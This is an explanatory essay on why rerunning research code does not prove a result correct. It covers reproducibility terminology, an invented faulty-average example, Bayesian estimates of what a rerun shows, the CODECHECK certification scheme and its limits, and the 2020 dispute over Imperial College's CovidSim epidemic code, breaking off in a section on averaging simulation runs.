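# Rerunning research code: why a reproduced result can still be wrong

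## What rerunning research code tests and what it leaves untested

Most fields of science and engineering now depend on computers for their results. Economists run survey files through statistical programs, epidemiologists simulate the spread of a disease, and neuroscientists model the firing of nerve cells. A computational study has four parts. The data are the measurements or starting values. The code is the programs that process them. The output is whatever the programs print or draw, such as numbers, tables and figures. The claim is what the authors write about the world based on that output. Readers of a journal article normally see the claim and some of the output, and have to trust the data and the code without seeing them.

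Rerunning a study means executing its original code on its original data and comparing the new output with the published output. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) traces the movement for this kind of check to the early 1990s. Jon Claerbout, who worked on seismic recordings, wanted researchers to share data and code openly because small coding mistakes can lead to serious errors in reported results. Buckheit and Donoho later paraphrased him as saying that an article about computational science is merely advertising, and that the actual scholarship is the complete software and the instructions that generated the figures.

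Many studies fail even this test. Among the few direct attempts the National Academies collected, Chang and Li tried to reproduce 67 economics papers and succeeded with half. Moraila and colleagues got the software to build for 108 of 231 computer-systems studies.

Passing the test is still a long way from being right. Whether a reader should believe the claim depends on five questions:

1. Does the code produce the output that the authors reported?
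2. Does the code carry out the method that the authors describe in the paper?
3. Are the data what the authors say they are?
4. Does the method suit the question?
5. Does the claim hold in the world?

Rerunning a study's code tests only whether it reproduces the reported output. A rerun uses the same data, code and method, so it repeats any mistake in them. The National Academies note in a footnote that rerunning faulty source code gives consistent but incorrect results. In a 2013 Simply Statistics blog post, *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research*, the biostatistician Roger Peng granted that reproducible work brings transparency and lets others reuse the data. But most readers want to know whether the authors analysed the data appropriately, and Peng wrote that "reproducibility does not guarantee validity or correctness of the analysis".

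Collberg and colleagues measured how often computer scientists' code was available and would build with reasonable effort. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) points out that they did not check whether each run gave the results in the paper, or whether the code implemented what the paper described. Whether code runs, whether it gives the published numbers and whether it does what the paper describes are separate questions, and evidence on one is not evidence on the next.

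### Reproducibility, replication and reimplementation

Rerunning research code tests reproducibility, which the National Academies define as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. They treat the word as a synonym for computational reproducibility.

A rerun can be consistent with the original result without matching it exactly. For most programs a checker can expect the same number down to the last digit. But large simulations split a sum among many processors and may add the pieces in a different order each time, and in computer arithmetic the order can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The National Academies therefore allow agreement within an accepted range, provided researchers first understand the numerical causes of the variation. Without that condition, a generous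 tolerance could hide a real discrepancy.

Replication, in the National Academies' sense, means asking the same scientific question again with newly collected data. According to *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), this definition keeps the theory, hypothesis and interpretation the same, while the investigators, implementation, hardware, data and analysis can all differ. A replication can therefore expose a fluke in the original sample, which a rerun cannot. It is also harder to interpret than a rerun, because a failure may come from an error in either study or from an unnoticed difference between the two settings.

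Reimplementation falls between the two, keeping the method but replacing the code. A second programmer works from the paper's description, without copying the original program, and compares the results. Stodden, Bailey and colleagues, in *Setting the Default to Reproducible*, the record of a December 2012 workshop, call research "confirmable" when others can reach its main conclusions in this way. Programmers sometimes reimplement a method to make it faster. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) describes how Burlingame and colleagues rewrote the PhenoGraph algorithm to run on graphics processors, aiming for the same results as the original. A mistake in the first program is unlikely to recur in the second, so agreement is decent evidence that the code carries out the described method. Disagreement is less informative, because either program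 could be wrong or the description could be too vague to follow.

Papers on this subject use "replicable" and "reproducible" in conflicting ways. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, defined "replicability" as applying to work with the original authors' materials and "reproducibility" to work with entirely new ones, the reverse of the National Academies' choice. Stodden and colleagues also call research "replicable" when others can duplicate its results, for instance by running the authors' code. Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, call work "replicable" when its published description is good enough for others to obtain the results without the original code. Depending on the writer, "the study replicated" can mean that someone reran the code, reimplemented it or did a fresh experiment.

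### Verification and validation

"Verification" and "validation" cause similar trouble, and the stakes are higher because both words sound like approval.

Engineers who build simulations give "verification" and "validation" strict meanings. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of a mathematical model, and validation as determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Suppose an engineer models falling objects with an equation that leaves out air resistance. The program could pass verification by solving that equation correctly to ten decimal places. Validation requires dropping objects and timing them. The model would do well enough for a stone falling from a table but fail badly for a feather. For an epidemic model such as Imperial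 College London's CovidSim, validation means comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths.

Much of mathematics has no physical observations to compare results with, so "verification" and "validation" there refer to checks within mathematics. Stodden and colleagues suggest that mathematicians validate a computer's algebra by repeating it in a second software package. They also describe formal verification, in which a program called a proof assistant builds a proof step by step from axioms, as researchers have done for the four-colour theorem. A mathematician can therefore call a result validated without any observation, which would be a misuse of the word in engineering.

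Nüst and Eglen (2021) use "verification" and "validation" more loosely in *CODECHECK*, which describes an initiative in which an independent person reruns a paper's code and writes a certificate. They cite Stodden and colleagues, but they take verification to mean checking that code generates the claimed output, and validation to mean checking that it implements the right algorithm for the research problem. In their sense, a successful rerun verifies a result. It does not in the engineers' sense, or by Stodden and colleagues' own definition, because a program that solves its equations wrongly will reproduce the same wrong solution. Neither of the looser checks compares results with observations, so a paper could pass both and still be wrong about the world.

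### An average that is wrong on every run

A small invented study shows how these checks can give different results. Five patients had the same operation and took 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14 days to recover. The authors write that they averaged all five recovery times. But their script drops the last value in the file before averaging, perhaps because the programmer expected a row of totals at the bottom. It averages 2, 4, 4 and 6 and prints 4.0, which the authors publish as the average recovery time in days.

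Anyone who reruns the script, on any machine, will get 4.0 every time, which matches the paper. The correct average is 30 divided by 5, or 6.0, so the code does not do what the authors describe.

Anyone can catch the error by hand when there are only five numbers, but finding it among fifty thousand rows and several hundred lines of code takes a deliberate search. A careful reader of the code could notice the line that drops a value. A second programmer who worked only from the sentence "we averaged all five recovery times" would get 6.0 and question the difference. A tester could also run the script on a list whose average is already known, which is how the National Research Council describes the verification of code. But if that list is 5, 5 and 5, the faulty script correctly prints 5.0, because dropping one of several equal numbers doesn't change the average. The Council warns that even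 a program that behaves as expected on many tests may contain errors.

Suppose the script is repaired so that it does what the paper describes. It prints 6.0, and a reimplementation agrees with it. The authors conclude that patients in their region take six days to recover on average. But all five patients came from a clinic that sends its frailest cases to a hospital elsewhere. If a fifth of the region's patients are frail and need 26 days each, while the rest need 6, the regional average is 10 days (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26). The authors are then wrong about what their data represent, and their claim about the region is false even though every rerun prints 6.0.

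Collecting new data might not help here. A second team that recruited patients at the same clinic would probably land near 6 again and report a successful replication. The National Academies illustrate this kind of error with three arrows bunched tightly in the outer ring of a target, shot by an archer who is precise but inaccurate. Someone who cannot see the bull's eye may mistake the tight grouping for accuracy, when it reflects only a consistent bias.

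Even if the sample is fair, the average may be the wrong measure. The patient who took 14 days pulls it up, so a hospital manager who wants to know about a typical patient may find the median, or middle value, more useful. The median is 4, which happens to be the number the broken script printed, so a checker who computed the median by mistake would wrongly conclude that the script had calculated the average correctly.

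Many simulations use random numbers, so a rerun can reproduce a result that arose by chance. A computer generates these numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed and software should give the same sequence each time. Code that gives identical output for identical input and seed is called deterministic, and its results are easy to reproduce. Benureau and Rougier wrote a ten-step random walk in which each step goes up or down by one with equal chance. With the seed 439, in the versions of Python they used, all ten steps go up, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand runs. If an author published only that run, readers would see a steady climb, and anyone who reran it with the same seed and software would see the same climb. Repeating the simulation with many seeds tests whether the conclusion holds.

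### How far a successful rerun should raise belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on all this. It starts from a prior probability, the degree of belief before the evidence comes in, and yields a posterior probability, the degree of belief afterwards. Here the evidence is that a rerun succeeded. Call a result right if the authors' conclusion is true. Let *p* be the prior probability that it is right, *a* the share of right results that rerun successfully, and *b* the share of wrong results that do. Then:

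probability that the result is right, given a successful rerun = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 600 of 1,000 published results are right, and that 95% of the right results and 90% of the wrong ones rerun successfully. Then 930 results rerun successfully, of which 570 are right and 360 are wrong. A successful rerun should therefore raise a reader's confidence that a result is right only from 60% to 570/930, or about 61%.

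Suppose instead that only half of the wrong results rerun successfully. Then 570 right results and 200 wrong ones succeed, and belief rises to 570/770, about 74%. Right results rerun as often as before, so the whole gain comes from the wrong results that fail. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If right and wrong results succeeded equally often, a rerun would provide no evidence about the conclusion, however high the success rate.

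The usefulness of a rerun therefore depends on why results are wrong. A rerun catches errors introduced between the code and the published page, such as a number copied incorrectly into a table or a figure produced by an older version of the program. Results that are wrong because of a coding slip, a biased sample or an unsuitable method reproduce as easily as right ones. Someone who thinks careless handling of output is the main problem in a field should set *b* low and value reruns highly, while someone who worries mostly about samples and methods should set it close to *a*.

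A second successful rerun under the same conditions adds almost no evidence, because deterministic code that gave the published output once will almost certainly give it again. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the formula a second time.

A failed rerun lowers belief in the conclusion. In the first setting, 30 right results and 40 wrong ones fail, so belief drops from 60% to 30/70, about 43%. That is a much bigger change than the one-point rise after a success, but the conclusion still has a fair chance of being true, because right results sometimes fail too. Benureau and Rougier found that their walk, with the seed fixed at 1, gave one sequence in Python 3.2 and another in Python 3.3. Their program had no errors, but Python's random-number routine had changed between the two versions.

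When code is poorly packaged, a failed rerun can be nearly useless as evidence that a result is wrong. The National Academies report that when the *American Journal of Political Science* began to have every article reproduced before publication, only 8 of the first 116 succeeded on the first attempt. If, again for illustration, 10% of right results and 5% of wrong ones pass on the first attempt, a first failure lowers the probability that a result is right only from 60% to about 59%.

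The formula also treats a rerun as just a pass or a fail, but the person doing it usually has the code and data open and may examine them. The National Academies cite an economist whose attempt to reproduce earlier results exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers in the field were using. Finding those errors took more than comparing two sets of numbers, and it would have been much harder without access to the materials.

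## CODECHECK and the stated limits of its certificates

Stephen Eglen, of the University of Cambridge, and Daniel Nüst, now at TU Dresden, started CODECHECK in 2019 with a small grant from the Mozilla Foundation. They wanted someone other than the authors to run the code behind a paper and publish the code, the data and a record of the run. In a 2021 interview, Nüst and Eglen complained that papers still commonly promise data on request. A CODECHECK certificate, by contrast, means that the materials are already available and that somebody else has reproduced the results.

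The first plan for CODECHECK was a cloud platform where codecheckers would work and archive a snapshot of each computing environment. According to CODECHECK's own history, the team dropped the idea because such a platform takes a lot of money and effort to run, and because a new tool does not by itself change how authors, editors and reviewers work. They settled on a procedure that people can follow with free, existing tools.

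### From submission to certificate

Nüst and Eglen describe six steps involving an author, a publisher and a codechecker. Ordinary peer reviewers may assess the same paper, but they work separately.

1. The author submits the manuscript with its code and data, which need not be public yet. Ideally a colleague has already tried to run the code from the written instructions.
2. The publisher finds a codechecker, much as it would find a peer reviewer. The codechecker and the author then talk to each other directly.
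3. The codechecker follows the instructions, runs the code and checks whether some or all of the paper's results come out. If something breaks, they ask the author for help or a repair and try again. This goes on until the run succeeds or the codechecker concludes that the work is not reproducible.
4. The codechecker writes a certificate that describes how they ran the code and includes copies of the figures or tables they generated.
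5. The codechecker deposits the certificate, code and data in an open archive, usually Zenodo, a free repository for research files. Some materials stay out because of their size, licence or sensitivity.
6. The publisher links the paper, certificate and materials to one another, and can pass the certificate to editors and reviewers who are still judging the paper.

A journal could require a CODECHECK before sending a paper to reviewers, run it alongside the review, or offer it after acceptance as an extra mark of merit. The earlier the check happens, the more it can affect the decision to publish. The founders like a check after publication least, partly because publishers hesitate to change published articles.

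Journals can vary the steps, but all CODECHECKs share five principles. The most important one for reading a certificate is that codecheckers record problems but do not investigate or fix them. When the code fails, they tell the author and wait. The founders' reasoning is that authors find it hard to judge how much documentation a stranger needs, and many give up and write none, so talking with a codechecker who is stuck gets them to write the missing instructions.

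A codechecker would therefore certify the invented recovery study, because its faulty script still prints the published 4.0. They might notice the faulty line and mention it, but looking for it is not their job.

Because authors make the repairs, the code that passes may also differ from the code behind the original manuscript. Suppose a manuscript reports 4.0, the first run gives 4.2, and the author then changes a setting that brings the answer back to 4.0. The final run would succeed, but readers would want to know about the change. Nüst and Eglen expect certificates to mention any issues that came up, but they leave the contents to the codechecker's judgment and reject fixed checklists because every workflow is different.

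The remaining principles concern people and openness. Codecheckers and authors should communicate directly, because code often depends on undocumented features of the author's machine. Codecheckers should get public credit, since a check takes about as long as a peer review. The workflow must be auditable, with everything a third party needs to investigate further. The scheme is also "open by default and transitional by disposition". Code and data become public along with the certificate unless there is a strong reason not to publish them, such as patient privacy, and the founders would be happy for ordinary peer review to absorb the whole procedure.

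### Certificate 2020-012

Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, reran the analysis in a report by an Imperial College London team on the spread of COVID-19 in each US state. The report used much of the same code as the team's study of European lockdowns, which he had checked under certificate 2020-011. Certificate 2020-012 is ten pages long and fairly typical of the format.

The certificate opens with a table giving the paper's title, authors and version (the second, of 28 May 2020), the codechecker's name, the date of the check and the address of the code. In the summary, Eglen writes that the report's key findings "were reproducible" and that his results were "qualitatively similar" to the published ones. He attributes the numerical differences to the random draws in the analysis. He regenerated Figures 4 to 8. The code for Figures 1 to 3 was missing, and he did not try to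 work through all the figures in the appendix.

The second page lists thirteen output files, each with its size and the published figure to compare it with. Five of them make up Figure 8, one each for Washington, New York, Massachusetts, Florida and California.

Eglen then gives notes on the run. The software environment from his earlier check lacked some packages, and a system administrator had to install extra libraries. The first full run failed because he had an old version of rstan, a package for fitting statistical models. A short test run took 41 minutes and the full run took 17 hours. These notes will be more useful than the verdict to anyone who wants to repeat the analysis.

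The next five pages show the regenerated figures, which a reader can compare with those in the paper. They don't always look the same. The published Figure 4 orders the states by R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, while Eglen's version orders them roughly alphabetically. He explains that the authors had edited some figures after the code drew them. The rerun doesn't cover that editing, so the codechecker would catch a mistake made at that stage only by comparing the two versions closely.

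The certificate includes a short standard text, just before the list of software versions at the end, with the sentence "A CODECHECK does not check whether the original computation analysis is correct." According to the same text, the materials are free to download, so readers can study them themselves.

This certificate addresses the first of the five questions, whether the code produces the reported output, for five of the report's eight main figures. Eglen gives no tolerance and does not report how far his numbers were from the published ones, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical estimate moved by one per cent or by twenty. The National Academies would want an accepted range. Eglen attributes the differences to randomness, which is plausible, and anyone who doubts it can measure them from the deposited files.

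The certificate also applies only to the version he ran. Nüst and Eglen cite this check as a case where the paper changed during peer review and they had to check it again.

### What counts as the same result

CODECHECK's founders, Nüst and Eglen, ask only that the code runs and generates the output files that the author claims. They do not require the output to match the paper exactly. Random draws and differences between operating systems can change it, so they prefer a person's judgment to an automatic comparison. In the Research Data Alliance's *P22 Asynchronous Discussion*, Eglen wrote that codecheckers look for the same outputs "for some definition of 'same'".

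In slides for an April 2026 talk, Nüst and Eglen described an even narrower test, in which codecheckers confirm that the code generates the expected number of output files but do not check what is in them. But according to another slide from the same talk, the codechecker moves on to the certificate only if the new results match the author's. In the 2021 interview, the founders also said that a certificate guarantees reproduced results.

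These promises are quite different. If codecheckers only counted files, thirteen badly wrong graphs would pass. If they compare results, somebody has to look at the graphs, as Eglen did for the US report. The founders may mean that comparison is normal practice and counting files is the minimum, but a reader has to open the certificate to find out which was done. The accompanying badge reads "code works". Nüst and Eglen admit that a badge reduces the check to a yes or no and could confuse people about how much was checked.

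The certificate's name varies too. On its home page, CODECHECK calls it a "certificate of executable computation", but the history page uses "reproducible" instead of "executable". "Executable" is the weaker word and fits the minimum better, because code can run and still print a number that appears nowhere in the paper.

Some checks do not run the full analysis. When a computation would take days, Nüst and Eglen suggest that authors supply a small "toy" dataset, and two of the first 25 certificates cover analyses run on a subset of the data. A toy example can show that the programs work together, but not that they produced the published numbers, which came from the full dataset.

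### Why the founders accept a low bar

Nüst and Eglen call the check "mechanical" and "a low bar". A codechecker is not required to judge whether the methods suit the data, as a statistical reviewer does, or to read the program closely and comment on how it is written, as a code reviewer does. One with the skill and time may go that far, and the founders can imagine a codechecker recommending a full code review to the editor. But when they match people to papers, they put technical skill ahead of knowledge of the subject, because someone who cannot set up the software cannot do the check. This is sensible if the aim is to get the code running, but it means that the person who runs an epidemic model may not recognise an absurd death toll.

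The CODECHECK team acknowledges that someone could cheat. An author could put finished figures in the package and write a script that just copies them into the output folder. The script would run and produce the expected files without calculating anything. The April 2026 slides include the line "Very easy to cheat the system, but who cares?"

The founders are not very concerned about this because the materials become public. Anyone who later opens that script will see the trick, and future investigators may have better tools for finding it. Nüst and Eglen compare this to storing athletes' blood samples until laboratories can detect today's doping. They also compare the codechecker to a forensic photographer, who records details for an investigator to examine later. They hope that authors will not cheat if they know their code will be open.

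This argument is reasonable for fraud, since the risk of exposure can deter someone who knows they are cheating. It doesn't work for honest mistakes, because that risk can't deter an author who doesn't know about a bug, so any benefit depends on someone reading the code later. The founders concede that it was too soon in 2021 to say whether checked code gets more reuse, and the argument is weaker still when privacy rules keep the data closed.

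Nüst and Eglen's stronger argument is that a check takes little time, usually two to five hours, including writing the certificate but excluding computing time. Early-career researchers can do it and may learn something from it. It also deals with the obstacles that most often stop a stranger from rerunning code, such as missing files and instructions. The common errors they list are mostly mundane, like a file path that exists only on the author's laptop or a package without a README, the text file that explains how to start. The author can fix each one in a few minutes, but left unfixed it can prevent anyone else from running the code.

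CODECHECK certificates also guarantee less than some alternatives. Code Ocean, a commercial service, keeps code and its computing environment together online so that readers can run it again. CODECHECK's founders describe Code Ocean's goal as making code reproducible forever for everyone, whereas CODECHECK checks whether it was reproducible once for someone else. *A web service for independent reproduction of computations underlying biomedical research*, an early CODECHECK project statement, had already ruled out a permanent guarantee, describing the certificate as a time-stamped record from around the date of publication.

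At two to five hours a check, a group with 100 volunteer hours could complete between 20 and 50 codechecks. If a thorough code review took 25 hours (a figure chosen only for illustration), the same group could review four papers. The codechecks would turn up far more missing files and mismatched figures, and the reviews would turn up more programming mistakes. The better use of the time depends on how often each kind of error occurs in the field and how much damage it does. Nüst and Eglen prefer to raise their demands gradually, because they think cultural change takes time and do not want to leave practitioners behind.

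### A register without failures

All of the first 25 checks succeeded, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the 25 were far from a random sample of published research. Six were demonstrations for the project itself, and in three of those, one project member checked code that another had written. The five COVID-19 checks came from the founders' own initiative or their community contacts, and no journal had asked for them. Six more came from a geography conference where Nüst served as a reproducibility reviewer. Authors who agree to have their code checked are probably better prepared than most.

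The procedure also makes failure rare. The author can keep trying for as long as the codechecker is willing, and the certificate records the final outcome. The *American Journal of Political Science*, by contrast, recorded only 8 successes in 116 first attempts. Equally careful authors could produce both records, because the journal's figure excludes later attempts.

In 2021 Nüst and Eglen had no process for recording a failed check. They recommended that codecheckers share the results of an unfinished attempt only with the authors. Their April 2026 slides still include the remark that the speaker has "yet to fail in a reproduction". Similarly, AGILE, the geography conference series, publishes a reproducibility review if the attempt succeeds at least in part, according to its *Reproducibility Review and Guidelines*.

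Each entry in the register is good evidence that a named person ran one paper's code on a certain date and got the listed outputs. The register gives no success rate, because it leaves out unsuccessful attempts. It also gives almost no information about papers that are not in it. Suppose one journal started 50 checks and finished them all, while another started 200 and gave up on 150. Their registers would look the same, but an uncertified paper at the second journal may well be one whose code nobody could get to work.

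How much a certificate should raise a reader's confidence in a paper's results depends on how often wrong results fail the check. That rate cannot be worked out from a list of successful checks.

The founders keep failures private because a failed check does not mean that the research is bad, and often means only that the instructions were poor. They also doubt that naming papers whose code would not run would make research more reproducible, and they worry that it would scare authors off sharing anything. Some evidence suggests that authors withdraw their papers when asked for their materials. The editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa asked 41 authors for raw data before sending their papers to review, and 21 withdrew. But he had not threatened to publish anything, so his experience does not show how much publicity would add to the deterrent.

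The founders' worry seems fair for a voluntary scheme, since few authors would volunteer for a test that could only embarrass them. That worry is harder to defend at a journal that checks every submission, and Nüst and Eglen leave open what such a journal should do when a check fails. They admit that a codechecker who spends five hours on a hopeless package may get no public acknowledgement, so their policy also fits poorly with the principle of credit.

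Others publish failures. *ReScience C*, a journal of replications, accepts reports on whether an article's code gives the published results, including reports that it does not. Anyone can post a full, partial or failed reproduction on the website SciGen.Report. CODECHECK could also publish how many checks it starts and how many it abandons each year, without naming any authors. Readers could then work out what share of checks are abandoned.

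### The ACM's badges

The Association for Computing Machinery attaches badges to papers in its journals and conferences to show what kind of review their artifacts (code, data and other research materials) have passed. Nüst and Eglen say that a completed CODECHECK certainly warrants the badge "Artifacts Evaluated – Functional" and likely "Artifacts Available". It might also warrant "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable", though codecheckers do not have to assess code quality. It does not warrant "Results Reproduced", because that badge requires, among other things, that the checkers replace some of the authors' materials with their own.

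A paper can therefore have a certificate whose summary calls its key findings reproducible and still fall short of the ACM's "Results Reproduced". A reader who knows only one of the two schemes could easily misread the other. The ACM's requirement is useful because a checker who replaces part of the authors' code may expose a mistake in that part. The check is then partly a reimplementation, so it goes some way towards answering the second question, whether the code does what the paper says.

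The ACM's badges distinguish availability, working code and reproduced results, which the phrase "code works" does not. But the ACM neither provides nor requires a particular review process, so the same badge could follow a quick check at one venue and a long one at another. A CODECHECK certificate at least includes an account of what the codechecker did. One ACM journal, *Transactions on Mathematical Software*, combines a badge with such an account by publishing a reviewer's report next to the paper. It had published fifteen of these reports by December 2020, all at the authors' request.

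In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible*, López-Moreno, Dolores-Cuenca and Kim (2026) want to change the ACM scheme so that independent researchers can submit checks after a paper is published. The journal would then show the resulting badge in the article's metadata. CODECHECK's founders like this timing least, but it would allow checks of papers already in print.

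### The scheme in 2026

The register has grown slowly. It held 25 certificates in December 2020, and CODECHECK (2022) counted 51 in August 2022, just after AGILE's reproducibility committee had reproduced 16 papers from that year's conference. CODECHECK restarts its certificate numbering each year and has a public code repository for certificate 2026-019, so it has probably assigned at least 19 numbers in 2026, though an assigned number doesn't mean the check succeeded.

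More institutions take part in CODECHECK now than in 2020, when its first certificate went to a paper in the journal *GigaScience*. In 2025 CODECHECK announced its first check for the *Lifecycle Journal*, a new journal from the Open Science Framework, and new checking services at Amsterdam University Medical Center and TU Delft. Volunteers can also trade checks through a "give one get one" exchange that CODECHECK has been building.

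Delft University of Technology began offering its researchers free checks in autumn 2024 but got few requests. It then partnered with 4TU.ResearchData, a repository where Dutch researchers deposit software and data, which could invite authors to have their code checked when they uploaded it. Three publications had passed by June 2025. 4TU.ResearchData has since opened the pilot to researchers at four universities and reports that most checks so far have finished within a month. The low demand at Delft suggests that offering free checks isn't enough, so wider use will depend largely on whether journals start to require them.

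Small journals run by scholars often like the idea but lack the staff to manage another role in the review process. The TU Delft Library is paying for a plugin, due in 2026, that would build the codechecker's work into Open Journal Systems, the publishing software that many of them use. CODECHECK hopes that regular editors will then be able to handle certificates without extra effort. In the Research Data Alliance discussion, Eglen said he would like an independent organisation to employ full-time codecheckers, with journals and universities paying by subscription.

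Such an organisation would still face the same limits on computing power as volunteers. Eglen singles out machine learning, where a rerun may need more computing power than a codechecker can get. The April 2026 slides do not mention code written by AI systems. Under the current rules, a codechecker would treat it like any other code, because codecheckers do not assess code quality and need only the author's instructions to run it.

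## The 2020 dispute over Imperial College's epidemic code

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published a forecast that helped persuade the British government to lock the country down. When outside programmers got to read the code, many called it a mess, and opponents of lockdown took its faults as proof that the forecast was wrong. Stephen Eglen then reran the code for CODECHECK and came close to the published tables, which Imperial presented as an answer to the critics. The resulting certificate, number 2020-010, is CODECHECK's best known.

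### CovidSim and Report 9

CovidSim, the program behind the forecast, simulates an epidemic person by person. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) describes how it places simulated people on a map using detailed population figures and links them through households, schools, universities and workplaces. The disease spreads along these links. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge explains in a 2020 post for Communications of the ACM that in the simplest network models, each contact between an infected person and a healthy one has some probability of passing on the disease, and the program draws a random number to decide whether it does. CovidSim adds many assumptions, such as whether people without symptoms can infect others and what share of infected people die.

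Ferguson's group had built an earlier version to plan for pandemic influenza. Edeling and colleagues counted 940 inputs in the version they studied, though many, such as the vaccination settings, play no part in a COVID-19 run. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, the Imperial group that maintains the program, says a simulation of the whole UK takes about 20 gigabytes of memory and recommends a machine with 24 to 32 processor cores.

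The team published its forecast on 16 March 2020 as Report 9. Report 9 compared combinations of five measures: isolating suspected cases at home, quarantining their households, keeping over-70s apart from others, social distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. It considered both mitigation, which slows an epidemic without stopping it, and suppression, which tries to make case numbers fall and keep them low. In the suppression runs, schools close and general distancing begins once weekly new intensive-care cases pass a threshold, and both measures end when the number drops below a second, lower threshold. In one scenario these thresholds were 60 and 15.

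Horner and Symons (2020) note in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models* that the model predicted half a million deaths in the UK and 2 million in the United States if no measures were taken. According to Edeling and colleagues, the report's main message was that a government would have to combine several measures whichever aim it chose, and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Britain locked down later that month. Wooldridge calls the model one of the key drivers of that decision but leaves its exact role to formal inquiries.

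### From the release to the certificate

Imperial did not publish the code with the report. Ferguson's program was a single file of about 15,000 lines of C. Programmers from Microsoft and the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the well-known video game programmer John Carmack, spent weeks helping the team clean it up and split it into separate files. Imperial put the new version on GitHub in April.

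On 6 May the website Lockdown Sceptics (now The Daily Sceptic) posted *Code Review of Ferguson's Model*, a review of this code by "Sue Denim", a name that sounds like "pseudonym" (Denim, 2020). Denim claimed thirty years' experience of writing software, including eight at Google, and called for the retraction of every paper based on the code. Denim also suggested ending all funding for academic epidemiology and leaving the work to insurers.

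Newspapers and politicians picked up the charges. Two days later Daily Friend told South African readers in *Why the secrecy* (2020) that serious bugs had made the model non-deterministic. By mid-May a British newspaper was quoting experts who called the code "totally unreliable" and "a buggy mess". The MP David Davis questioned what he called "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

CODECHECK (2020) published its certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. In June, Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reported that the model was reproducible but that software engineers had called its code "horrible".

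Both sides quoted the same short series of posts by Carmack. Denim used his description of a single file "that had been worked on for a decade" and his guess that a machine had translated parts of it from Fortran, an older language. Imperial College London's press release about the certificate, *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, quoted his comment that the code "fared a lot better" under his analysis tools than much modern code. The programmer Holsti (2020) copied the whole series into a Usenet discussion, *Not to incite a language war but apparently the Corona lockdown was*. Carmack found bugs, but mostly in parts of the program that the runs never reached. He also thought there was some truth in the clichés about academic code. His opinion is some evidence about programming errors, but such tools cannot tell whether a formula for infection is right.

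### Same seeds, different epidemics

Denim's main criticism was that CovidSim gave different results when run with the same inputs and seeds. Several separate effects caused these differences, and only one was clearly a bug.

CovidSim first builds a network by assigning every simulated person to a household and, where applicable, to a school, university or workplace. It then runs the epidemic on that network. Each stage draws random numbers using its own pair of seeds.

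Runs with different seeds produce different epidemics, as they should. Chance matters most at the beginning, when only a few people carry the virus and each may infect nobody or several others. After that, growth is roughly exponential, so a run with a slow start peaks later than one with a fast start. According to the model's documentation, users should run it several times with different seeds and look at the average behaviour. Denim accepted this kind of randomness but objected to results that changed when the seeds stayed the same.

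Runs with the same seeds could give different results partly because the code used several threads, which are strands of work that a computer carries out side by side. Threads speed up building the network, but they finish in an unpredictable order. Suppose two children are competing for the last place in a simulated school and a different thread is handling each child. The thread that finishes first fills the place, so the child who gets it can change from one run to the next. In a GitHub reply quoted in the forum discussion *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, the developers explained that the model repeated exactly on one thread. With several threads, one part of the set-up produced networks that were statistically equivalent but not identical.

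The developers knew about this and accepted it. If the networks really are equivalent, rebuilding one has much the same effect as changing a seed, adding ordinary random variation to the forecast. However, nobody can record the order in which threads finished, so a user cannot recover that particular run.

The bug involved stored networks. Building a network takes so long that CovidSim can save one to a file and reload it. With the same seeds, a run that loads the saved network should give the same epidemic as the run that built it. A team at the University of Edinburgh found that it did not. The team wrote on GitHub that the two sets of results were "quite different", according to a newspaper article reposted in the forum thread *Corona virus* (2020). Denim put the gap at around 80,000 deaths after 80 days.

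According to the review, the developers first replied that they were "aware of some small non-determinisms", which they had long accepted because the model was random anyway. They suggested using a single thread, but the Edinburgh team tried this and still saw the difference. The developers then found the cause. The program used to switch to its second pair of seeds once the network was ready, so the epidemic began from the same random numbers whether the program had built the network or loaded it. A later change to how it reset the seeds had undone this. The developers corrected the code and said so on GitHub.

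Holsti (2020) called this an error in the program but denied that it was non-determinism. Each option led to its own sequence of random numbers, as if the seed had changed. Holsti also noticed that the two predicted curves had the same shape and height, but one was shifted slightly in time.

If a simulated epidemic kills 20,000 people a day around its peak, shifting its curve by four days changes the cumulative death count near the peak by about 80,000 but leaves the final total the same. That shift matters little to a government comparing the final death tolls of two policies, but much more to a hospital manager who needs to know which week the intensive-care beds will run out.

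The developers' first reply is more troubling than the bug. They expected their program to give slightly different answers, so they mistook a real fault for normal variation. They had accepted the variation before anyone had looked for its cause, the reverse of the order in the National Academies' rule on tolerances.

Some users also got different output on different computers, even with one thread. Holsti traced this to rounding. Some machines multiply two numbers, round, then add a third number and round again, while others do both steps together and round once. If both kinds kept only three significant digits, a machine that rounds twice would compute 1.23 × 4.56 as 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 would leave 0.01. The exact product is 5.6088, so a machine that rounds once would get 0.00880. Real computers keep many more digits, but in a long simulation a tiny difference can occasionally change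 whether someone is infected, after which the two runs diverge. This is a common issue in numerical programs and doesn't indicate a mistake in the model.

### Averaging and testing

Denim accused the team of averaging over many runs to cover up its bugs. Averaging is the normal way to handle a random simulation. The average of ten independent runs varies only about a third as much as a single run (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). But averaging reduces only errors that go up in some runs and down in others. If a faulty line added 20% to the deaths in every run, the average would also be 20% too high, even though it looked stable.

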